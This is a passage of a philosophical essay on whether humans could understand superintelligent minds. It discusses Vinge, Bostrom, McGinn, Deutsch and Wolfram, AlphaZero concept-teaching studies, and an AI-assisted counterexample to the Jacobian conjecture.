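Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, which treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another that stands much higher. He thought the sciences of mind gave a better picture. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and systems that can do only a few particular things. Animals have impressive skills but can barely abstract from their experience. In Hanson's view, a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot understand anything abstractly.

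A goldfish's failure to understand humans is poor evidence about whether a mind that can think abstractly could understand a far more capable one. If the gap in intelligence were the problem, a goldfish should understand a water flea, or at least another goldfish, fairly well. As far as anyone can tell, it understands neither.

Hanson argued that whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Humans can think abstractly and are learning more about minds. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or have them explained. People had learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious work. A group can also divide up a subject that is too large for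 one person, as groups already do with systems that no individual fully understands. Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, went further and argued that a broad-minded human with enough time and data could understand anything a future mind could do.

Hanson also pointed out that Vinge had successfully imagined strange minds. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Tines are doglike aliens. Each person is a small pack whose members think together, and the pack can lose a member and take in another. This is quite close to the merging and dividing that was supposed to make superhuman minds unknowable, yet readers can follow it. But Vinge could only write about a mind he could imagine, so the Tines don't rule out stranger ones.

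Hanson's argument is strong against the goldfish comparison, but knowing the general nature of a mind does not mean being able to follow its reasoning on a particular problem. Sharing the work among a group also depends on being able to divide the design into parts. With an airliner, one team can understand the engines and another the wings, and each needs to know only a little about the other's part. A thousand engineers might do no better than one at understanding a design that did not divide this way.

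### Bostrom: what goals and competition reveal

Bostrom found three separate ideas in Vinge's use of "singularity". The first is that technology will develop extremely fast, and the second is that superintelligence will exist. The third is an extreme prediction horizon, beyond which nothing can be predicted except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He was sympathetic to the first two, but pointed out that both could be true while people could still predict a good deal.

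He thought people underestimated how strong the claim of unpredictability is. It means that we cannot know anything about the world after a singularity, not only that we know little about it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, people should be able to predict some of their behaviour with economic reasoning. For example, two that wanted the same asteroid would probably rather bargain than fight if each expected to lose more in a fight than the asteroid was worth.

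Bostrom's most ambitious prediction was that we might be able to forecast the distant future just by knowing what the creators of the first superintelligence will care about. He argued that people will create that superintelligence or become it, so they should be able to influence its values, and advanced technology will then let it make the world match them. He called this the track hypothesis. Each set of values that the creators might plausibly have puts the future on one of a limited number of tracks, and events then continue towards whatever state of the world best satisfies those values. A superintelligence that cared only about park benches would turn as much of the universe as it could into park benches, though Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

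Bostrom said that this leaves a lot unknown. We might know that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would do it. We also could not imagine how such intense pleasure would feel. He conceded that posthumans might in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict much of what they did.

Predicting a superintelligence's behavior from its goals works only if its creators succeed in giving it the goals they intended. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made "a serious mistake". Such a mistake may be easy to make and hard to notice, and people would then make confident forecasts from the wrong values. This would be ordinary ignorance, because anyone who learned that the machine's goal was park benches would understand it immediately.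 Vinge's argument requires something that people could not understand even after being told.

### Nielsen: three hypotheses in one

Nielsen thought that Vinge's conception required three hypotheses, and he was sceptical of each:

- Dominant AI: machines will take over every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- Incomprehensibility: if that happens, we cannot make predictions about what follows.
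- Defeatism: new technology will achieve anything that physics allows, so it is pointless to try to make predictions.

He doubted that great intelligence leads to dominance, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and neither has displaced the other. If superintelligent machines settled in some niche that people hardly use, much of human life would continue as before and remain as predictable as it is now. That would undercut the last step of Vinge's argument, which assumes that the new minds will reshape everything. Vinge agreed that such coexistence was plausible, and added that people might not recognize the new arrival as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature.

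Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". To make a useful prediction, we need only have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable.

Physics also lets us rule out some futures. According to relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so even a superintelligence could very likely do neither. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future machines by thinking harder about what they already know.

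Nielsen admitted that these were not the most interesting limits, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics. We can know that a superintelligence cannot travel faster than light without knowing how it will treat people. He also noted that we can understand something and still be unable to predict it. We can also predict something without understanding it, as when we expect a much stronger chess player to win but cannot follow the reasons for their moves. Nielsen's argument therefore refutes the claim that we could predict nothing, but people might still be unable to follow how a superintelligence thinks.

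### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Hanson argued that any creature able to think as well as a human could grasp the outline of higher kinds of thought, even if it took a long time. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this.

Vinge's view that superhuman minds are unknowable was an intuition. He gave some reasons for it, but warned that several relied on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on comparing them to computer systems spread across many linked machines. His critic Hanson (1998) was most impressed by the idea that advanced technology might make entirely new ways of thinking possible. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson granted that there might be "styles of cognition" that were "radically different from ours".

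Vinge retreated to his milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he called "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" view of superhumans, like Hanson's, more and more plausible. He also did not expect superhumans to discover why anything exists, or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

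The original claim was about minds, but the milder one is about progress, so it could be true even if people fully understood what the new minds wanted. Evidence for it would be an advance that worked reliably but that no group of humans, however expert, could explain. Such an advance would be less understandable in a new way. Few people understand how a microprocessor works, but engineers can together account for every part.

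Vinge said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, though he did not tell his fans to stop discouraging analysis. He wrote that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because there is no use in thinking about something that nobody could possibly understand.

Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but he thought they still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people, in Hanson's view, would accept that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. He seemed to reason that faster processors bring faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while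 human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

Nine days later Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because Vinge was still saying that these changes would be harder to understand than other big changes. But very little was left of the idea that an opaque wall hides what comes after superhumans.

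### A superhuman with a human-sized self

In his reply, Vinge suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. People are already a bit like this. When you recognize an old school friend in the street, the name comes to you, but you have no idea how your brain did the difficult work of retrieving it.

Vinge imagined a creature much like a human but with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". He borrowed Minsky's idea that a mind is a society of simpler agents, none of which is intelligent alone. In a superhuman, this society would be far more complicated than ours and would correlate vast amounts of information outside consciousness. The agent at the top, perhaps no deeper than a person, would make decisions using what the lower agents supplied. If you asked it how to cure a disease, the answer might come to it just as a friend's name comes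 to you.

People could hold a conversation with the agent at the top, and might find it quite ordinary to talk to. They could ask it for a cure and test whether the cure worked. But they could not learn from the agent why its hunches were right, because it wouldn't know either. In this picture, the difference in intelligence no longer explains why humans can't understand the greater mind, since that mind does not understand itself. It might not fully know its own motives. People are often wrong about why they did something, and a mind with many more unconscious processes could be wrong more often.

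### The premise that carries the weight

The interesting dispute is over two of Vinge's premises, since there is nothing to understand if superhuman minds never arise. The first is that superhuman minds would differ from ours in kind. The second is that a lesser mind cannot understand a superior one that differs from it in kind. Each premise is plausible on some reading of "in kind", but it is hard to find one reading that makes both plausible.

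The phrase could refer to how a mind is built and organized. In that sense, Vinge makes a good case that superhuman minds would be different in kind, since no human can split into forty copies and merge again. But there is little reason to think this difference would prevent humans from understanding them. Biologists have learned a good deal about octopuses, which have most of their nerve cells in their arms, and about ant colonies, which make decisions that no single ant makes.

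Alternatively, a difference in kind could mean that the superior mind has a capacity that is needed to understand it and that the lesser mind lacks, as a goldfish lacks abstract thought. On this reading, it is almost true by definition that the lesser mind cannot understand the superior one. But then Vinge has to show that superhuman minds would have such a capacity and that humans lack it. Being able to copy and merge does not seem to be enough, because people can reason about copying and merging.

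Vinge's argument depends mainly on the premise that a lesser mind cannot understand a superior one of a different kind, and little evidence supports that premise. Goldfish and dogs are lesser minds, but they can barely think abstractly, if at all. Octopuses and ant colonies are built differently from humans but are not superior to them. None of these examples involves a mind capable of abstract thought trying to understand one far above it. Vinge's strong claim requires a second threshold, as far beyond human thought as abstraction is beyond a goldfish, and his comparisons with animals cannot show whether one exists.

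## Whether human understanding has an upper limit

Vinge could not point to a threshold above human thought, but other writers had already argued on different grounds that human understanding has a limit. They argue that the brain evolved to help people survive and reproduce, and that it would be surprising if it could also grasp every truth about the universe. Their opponents point out that a slow, simple computer can run any program that the most powerful computer can, if it has enough time and memory, and they think human thought is general in a similar way.

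### The case for a limit

The usual term for such a limit comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property or theory. A monkey, for example, can learn to avoid an electric fence but presumably can't form the concept of an electron. Electrons are real and natural whether or not a monkey can understand them.

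A closed mind may still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work, with every idea copied from the senses. Such a mind could watch water boil and wonder why. But it could never think of atoms, because nobody perceives them, so the physical world would puzzle it forever. McGinn believes humans are in this position when they ask how a brain produces consciousness.

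He took the general picture from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He thought that the mind's abilities and limits come from the same source. In his view, children can learn to speak from scraps of conversation because they are born expecting a language to have a certain structure, and the same expectations would make it hard for them to learn a language with a very different structure. He suspected that people's talent for science works the same way, leading them quickly to some theories and never to others.

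Fodor thought almost any mind would be unable to think some thoughts, a limit he called "epistemic boundedness." A mind has this limit if its built-in structure restricts which concepts it can form. Removing the structure would not help much, since the mind Hume described has very little of it and cannot even think about atoms.

In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn in the *London Review of Books*, Fodor wrote that, on McGinn's view, either we are not smart enough to explain consciousness or "we're smart in the wrong way". If what a mind can understand depends on what kind of mind it is, a more intelligent mind won't necessarily understand everything that a less intelligent one can. A superintelligence might, for example, understand consciousness but be unable to understand something that any child does.

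All this makes it plausible that some truths are beyond people, but it doesn't show which ones. Past attempts to identify them have gone badly. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter was permanently out of reach because our ideas of matter come from the senses. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Instruments, mathematics and analogies took people further beyond their senses than Locke could have foreseen.

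McGinn admits that the long failure to explain consciousness is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so he offers a further argument. There seem to be two ways to look for the property of the brain that explains consciousness. People can examine their own experience, but they learn only what a pain is like, not how the brain produces it. They can also study the brain, but there they find cells and chemicals, and the theories they invent to explain these only introduce more physical things. McGinn concludes that people can't find the property in either way.

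Arias Domínguez (2019), in the Spanish critique *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition and not really an argument, and that it takes no account of the sciences whose limits it is supposed to mark. That seems a little harsh, since McGinn does give reasons. But his conclusion holds only if there is no third route and no future science will change the first two, and it is hard to see how he could know either.

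### Having a theory without a feel for it

The ambiguity of "understanding" affects this argument. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish representational closure, being unable to produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, being unable to grasp that theory intuitively.

According to quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive. Physicists can still use the Schrödinger equation to correctly describe what particles do. If the theory is correct, they have access to the facts even though they have no feel for them.

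Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn's evidence concerns only the lack of a feeling of understanding. He describes theories that seem bizarre and make people's heads spin, and concludes that the true theory is out of reach. But a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth. Aristotle's physics made sense to people for centuries and was wrong. Such feelings can also change, since the idea that the earth moves once seemed as absurd as anything in quantum mechanics.

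Vlerick and Boudry also separate cognitive closure from ignorance that is not caused by the limits of the thinker's mind. Our location prevents us from observing anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and it would equally prevent a superintelligence on Earth. To establish real closure, someone would have to show that a question is beyond all possible future science, and McGinn has not done so. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that his argument fails to establish a limit on human minds, not that no limit exists.

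Their distinction makes the prospect of living beside superior minds look less bleak. People might have a correct theory of how such a mind works, and use it successfully, while finding the mind as strange as quantum mechanics. However, a physicist can learn the main equations of quantum mechanics in a few years and keep them in her head, and she lacks only a picture of what they describe. Suppose instead that the true theory of a superintelligence filled a library, and nobody could ever hold more than a thousandth of it in mind. Even if each concept were easy to grasp, it would be odd to say that anyone understood the theory.

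### The universality argument

Universality is the thesis that any mind able to reason abstractly can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and memory. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan believes a version of this, that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He compares minds to computers. A programmer could make his 1988 Amiga 500 do almost anything that his 2008 iMac could do, only much more slowly. The biologist Athena Andreadis, in a comment on the blog post *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), agreed that he was "formally correct", since even a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape is equivalent to any computer.

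Damien Sullivan had used the same comparison in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He thought a greater mind would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The first has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be more like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason except faith to believe that anything stands above us in that way. In his view, even a newborn superior mind that found all of humanity's theorems obvious would only have a head start.

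Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Every mind, including a superior one, works by carrying out some computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
3. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is a universal computer, because she can follow the instructions of any program.
4. So a person could carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking.
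5. Anyone who can carry out every step of a line of thought can understand it.
6. So a person could understand anything that a superior mind thinks.

Some philosophers reject step 1, but most people who argue about superintelligence accept it. Step 2 is a theorem, and step 3 is true if we ignore the limits of human patience and lifespan. Step 5 is the weak one, as the example of a person working through Deep Blue's program by hand shows.

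Suppose someone hands you a sheet of 784 numbers and a booklet of instructions. Following the instructions, you multiply the numbers by various other numbers, add the results in 30 groups, adjust each total by a simple rule, and then multiply and add again to get ten final totals. This takes 23,820 multiplications (784 × 30 in the first stage and 30 × 10 in the second). At ten seconds each, they take about 66 hours, or a little over eight working days. You find that the eighth total is the largest, and you write that down.

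You have just run a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The 784 numbers gave the darkness of each square in a 28-by-28 grid, the ten totals stood for the digits 0 to 9, and your answer means that the picture showed a 7. You carried out every step correctly without learning that there was a picture, even though you were capable of understanding it. If someone had told you to shade in the squares on graph paper, you would have seen the 7 at once.

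The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A commenter on the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applied the point to universality by imagining that he taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child could learn to perform each operation without understanding why, but if he forgot a step, he would be unable to work it out again.

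### Deutsch's stronger version

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends universality without relying on step 5. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that humans can explain anything that any other mind can explain. The forum post reproduces his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the problem is speed or memory, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. He argues that saying we lack some special quality of mind amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

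Deutsch argues that placing anything beyond human understanding amounts to appealing to the supernatural. McGinn's example of the monkey is a good reply, because monkeys cannot understand electrons and electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch's better argument is that the suggestion is arbitrary, since you could say of any puzzle that only superhumans can solve it without explaining anything. This is a good reason not to give up on a particular problem, but it is not much evidence that no limit exists. There might be a limit whether or not the idea of one helps anybody do science.

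In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divided his case into hardware and software. The hardware half is close to steps 1 to 3. He said that even if some people lacked a special piece of brain needed for love or mathematical insight, an artificial device could compute the signals that piece would have sent and send them instead.

Deutsch guessed that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, ordinary apes already have hardware good enough for quantum theory, yet they understand none of it. So having a universal computer for a brain is not enough, and understanding also depends on the program it runs. Deutsch believes that the human program, the ability to create explanations, is already universal. But in his book he allows that there might be other levels of universality short of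 a universal explainer, and he only "tentatively" assumes that human abilities all arrived in a single jump. If there are such levels, humans might be on one of them.

Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether all of them could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that brain damage would prevent a few people from doing so, but a group that large must differ in software, which includes culture and what people want to learn. He gave the example of his own relatives, who were forced to migrate and soon learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families still get very similar IQ scores, which looks more like an effect of hardware. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has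 measured, such as how adults treat a child at a certain age.

That is possible but seems strained. Still, the dispute doesn't settle whether human understanding has an upper limit. A person who learns slowly may eventually understand, and even if every literate adult could learn quantum computing, this would show only that everyone could reach the level of the best humans.

Deutsch and Vinge may have been talking about different kinds of humans. Deutsch said that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if it were easy, the result would be an enhanced human, and Vinge's claim was about unenhanced ones.

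### An explanation that takes 95 years to read

Sullivan admitted that some ideas might be too big for us, with more parts than we can hold in memory. This might be a much more serious obstacle than his comparison with old computers suggests.

If a superintelligence wrote a complete and honest explanation of how it reached some decision in a billion lines of plain English, someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years to finish it. She could grasp every concept in it, but she would probably die before finishing, and she would forget the early parts long before then.

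If someone could summarize the explanation in a hundredth of its length without losing anything important, she could read it in just under a year. Whether this is possible depends on how much pattern the explanation contains. There are 2^n different messages of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) descriptions that are at least ten bits shorter. Each description can stand for only one message, so no method can shorten more than one message in 512 by ten bits or more. But most messages are meaningless noise, which an explanation of a mind would not be. Scientists have been very good at finding short descriptions of things that looked hopelessly complicated.

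Some explanations may have no short version, though. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue without giving one colour to any three that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and that proof took up 200 terabytes. At 80 characters a line and three seconds a line, a person would need nearly 240,000 years to read it. Anyone can understand the result, and specialists understand the method, which was to have a computer split the problem into a huge number of cases and rule out each one. But the proof contains no brief reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825 and not at some other number.

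Notes keep people from forgetting the parts of an explanation, but they don't ensure that people see how the parts fit together. People can keep only about five to seven items in mind at once. One item can stand for many facts, as the word "inflation" does, so a reader who invents good concepts can hold more. She can't do this if each line she reads depends on a hundred others in a way that no concept captures.

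Tools can search the text for her. If she only wants to know whether the decision took her own town into account, a program might find the thousand lines that matter, and she could read them in 17 minutes. She would have to trust that the program had left out nothing relevant, unless an interactive proof could convince her of it.

A thousand people could split the reading, a million lines each, and finish in about 35 days. They would then need to connect what they had learned. If every pair of readers had to talk for ten minutes to find out whether their parts affect each other, each reader would have 999 conversations. These would take about three weeks of eight-hour days, which is quite practical. But if the important effects appeared only when three parts were compared, every group of three would have to meet. Each reader would belong to 498,501 groups, and ten-minute meetings would take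 about 28 years. Groups of four would take thousands of years. Hanson's idea of dividing up the subject would then hardly help.

In the forum discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, one commenter pointed out that a mind could be incomprehensible without being different in kind from a human one. Most people cannot follow one Einstein working at normal speed, so they would have little chance of following thousands of Einsteins working a thousand times faster. Even if universality is true, people could therefore fall further behind every day, because the superior mind would keep thinking while they tried to catch up.

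### Whether other minds would share our concepts

Even a superior mind's short explanations might use concepts that have no human equivalent. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that there is a limit to how foreign another mind's concepts could be. He rejected the idea that two groups might think so differently that neither could translate anything the other said. He reasoned that if we could translate none of a creature's noises, we would have no good reason to think they were a language. To translate some of them, we have to assume that the creature is right about most ordinary things. For example, we can't work out that a sound means "rain" unless the creature usually makes it when there is rain. So we can discover that another mind disagrees with us only after finding a lot that we agree on.

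This is a strong argument against the possibility of a superintelligence whose speech is wholly untranslatable, but a weaker one against the possibility that we could translate only part of it. A superintelligence could talk to us about rain, money and chess, and have other thoughts that we could not translate. The philosopher Thomas Nagel also objected, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that what exists should not depend on what we could recognize. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. If one of them adopted Davidson's argument, he might wrongly conclude that there are no thoughts he could not understand.

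Minsky gave a different reason to expect common ground. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that every intelligent being has limited time, space and materials, so it will have to develop ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that everyone who looks will find them. He and a colleague had tried thousands of the simplest possible computing machines. Most stopped or repeated themselves forever, and the few that did something more interesting tended to count. If arithmetic is the first useful idea that anyone finds, aliens will have it too.

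Minsky's argument works best for basic ideas. A superintelligence would very likely have the concepts of number, cause and bargain, since these are simple and useful. It is less clear that different minds would build the same complicated ideas from these, because many different ones may work equally well.

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), thinks minds could develop in many different directions. He believes that most complicated processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that in general the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. But every such process contains pockets where a shortcut exists. For example, astronomers can calculate where Mars will be in ten years without following its orbit day by day. Wolfram treats concepts as ways of using these shortcuts. There are infinitely many pockets,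 so minds that explore different ones would build different sets of abstractions.

Wolfram accepts something close to steps 2 and 3 of the universality argument, and thinks that even quite simple systems in nature can perform computations as sophisticated as any. Yet he does not conclude that we could understand every mind, because brains take in a great deal of information, compress it and decide what to do next, rather than running arbitrary programs. The amount they can compress depends on their size. Human languages have around 30,000 common words. A creature with a bigger brain might have millions, and might say in one word what takes us a paragraph.

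How much this would shut us out depends on whether hard ideas require bigger brains or only more teaching. Wolfram suspects it is a mixture. In his experience, most advanced abstractions don't feel structurally different once you understand them, and ideas from his programming language that seemed baffling decades ago now take only some education to understand. But combinators, a notation from the 1920s that reduces all computation to a few rules for rearranging symbols, are still almost impenetrable to most people, and he suspects bigger brains wouldn't help. He has also found that people can usually move up only one level of abstraction at a time, and need months or years to get used to each level before the next.

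This testimony is useful because Wolfram has spent nearly half a century designing ways to express abstract ideas, but it is biased. He can report how an abstraction felt after he understood it, but any he could never understand would be missing from his sample.

He expects that a bigger brain could explain its thoughts to us at least roughly, as we might explain ours to a five-year-old. He also allows that whole abstractions might be beyond us, and compares us to a dog that listens to people discussing philosophy and occasionally recognizes the word "sit". These possibilities differ more than he suggests. A five-year-old who hears that the moon pulls on the sea has learned something true about tides and can build on it later, while the dog has learned nothing about philosophy.

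### What each side would have to show

Defenders of universality would have to show that the human way of making explanations has no gaps. Showing that a brain can compute anything isn't enough, since an ape's brain may be able to do that too. Their best evidence is the growth of science. People keep inventing concepts their ancestors lacked, such as the gene and the electromagnetic field, and nobody has yet found a point at which this stops. But we would see the same record if there were a limit that science had not yet reached.

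They would also have to show that a person could understand the explanations within a lifetime. Deutsch's claim, even if true, puts no limit on how long an explanation can be. A person who wanted to know why a superintelligence had refused her a medical treatment would gain very little from learning that she could in principle understand the answer, if doing so would take longer than she could live.

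People who argue that human understanding has a limit can't give an example of a truth beyond it, because they would have to understand that truth to state it. They can only refer to one indirectly, as McGinn does when he speaks of whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They would then have to rule out every more ordinary reason for failing to find it, including bad luck, poor teaching and too little time. Sullivan, who argued against a limit, saw the same difficulty and admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

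A superintelligence might provide evidence that nobody can get now. Suppose it had a theory of consciousness that correctly predicted the results of experiments that no human theory could predict. People would have good reason to think that there was something to understand. If the superintelligence tried to teach the theory to thousands of able students for decades, and none of them could apply it to a new case without help, that would be fairly strong evidence of closure. It would not be proof, since the teacher might be unwilling or just bad at teaching. But if even one student learned the theory, that would show that it was within human reach.

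## What people understand of AI systems that already surpass them

Researchers have already run a small version of that teaching experiment, with the chess program AlphaZero as the teacher and four of the world's best players as the students.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero never studied human games, but an early study by its makers at DeepMind suggests that it learned some of the concepts humans use to understand chess. According to The Decoder, the team took about 100,000 human games and calculated familiar quantities for each position, such as how safe the king was. They then checked whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers gave the same values, and found a good deal of overlap. During training, the network learned the values of the pieces first, and then a lot of opening knowledge in a short time.

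This method finds only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the others:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. The researchers compared lines that it preferred with lines that it rejected.
2. They searched for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger in the preferred lines. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
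3. They kept a candidate only if it passed two tests. It had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and a weaker version of the program had to improve when it trained on examples of the concept.
4. They picked positions that illustrated the surviving concepts especially well and turned them into puzzles.

Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the students as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts for them or explained them in words. All four did better on the new puzzles.

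This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that people can take an idea from a stronger mind and apply it to a new case, which is close to following its reasoning. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. When the study appeared in a journal, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called it preliminary and a proof of concept. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded every idea that a weaker program failed to learn. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's new ideas are within human reach, but not whether people could learn the discarded ones.

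Some evidence suggests that a strong player's less human ideas may be important. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. This might mean that the network goes on to use concepts people lack, or that the deeper layers no longer need the human concepts because earlier layers have already used them to narrow down the move.

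### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be very good.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human play improved after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves became better on average.

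So people learned something from the machines, but we can't tell from game records how well they understood it. A professional can memorize an opening that a program rates highly without knowing why it works. The rise in new moves suggests that players did more than copy, although a move that is new in human games may still have come from a program. Even with this improvement, the best programs still beat every professional.

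### From a machine's answer to a human explanation

In games it is hard to tell whether someone has understood a move or only learned to play it. The difference is clearer in mathematics, because people can check a result without explaining it. One case from July 2026 is short enough to work through.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, you can undo the map that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²) by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near a point. If it is not zero there, the map never sends two points in a small enough neighbourhood to the same place. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere,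 another polynomial map can undo the whole map.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, refuted it on social media. His message, which became the title of an article, Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, came with an explicit map in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by the AI model Claude Fable led to the map. In one form, it turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

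a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 12xy² + 9x²y³

c = x³z + 3x²y − 2x

The Jacobian determinant of this map is 2 everywhere, so according to the conjecture the map should be reversible. But it sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), so nobody given only (0, 2, 0) can tell which of the three it came from.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this. For (1, −1, 5), xy is −1, so 1 + xy is zero and a is 0. Then b is −1 + 12 − 9 = 2, and c is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. Checking the determinant by hand takes longer, but the Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for it. Ramos and colleagues verified the map with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, and others published independent checks on the day of the announcement.

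At that point people knew that the conjecture was false but had little idea where the map came from. On his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Part of the explanation is easy to see if you rewrite c as x(x²z + 3xy − 2), which is zero when either x or the expression in brackets is zero. When x is zero, a is z + 4y² and b is y, so you can get any values of a and b by choosing y and z. Points with x = 0 therefore reach every result in which c is zero. Any point where the bracket is zero, such as (1, −1, 5), also makes c zero, so it must share its result with a point where x = 0. The collision no longer looks like luck, and the same argument gives infinitely many others.

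It is harder to see why the determinant stays at 2, but a symmetry helps. If you halve x, double y and multiply z by four, then xy does not change, a becomes four times as large, b doubles and c halves. This greatly restricts which terms can appear in the formulas. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen likewise found that simple properties account for the combinations of x, y and z that occur, but they left the coefficients, such as the 12 and the 9, as an open problem.

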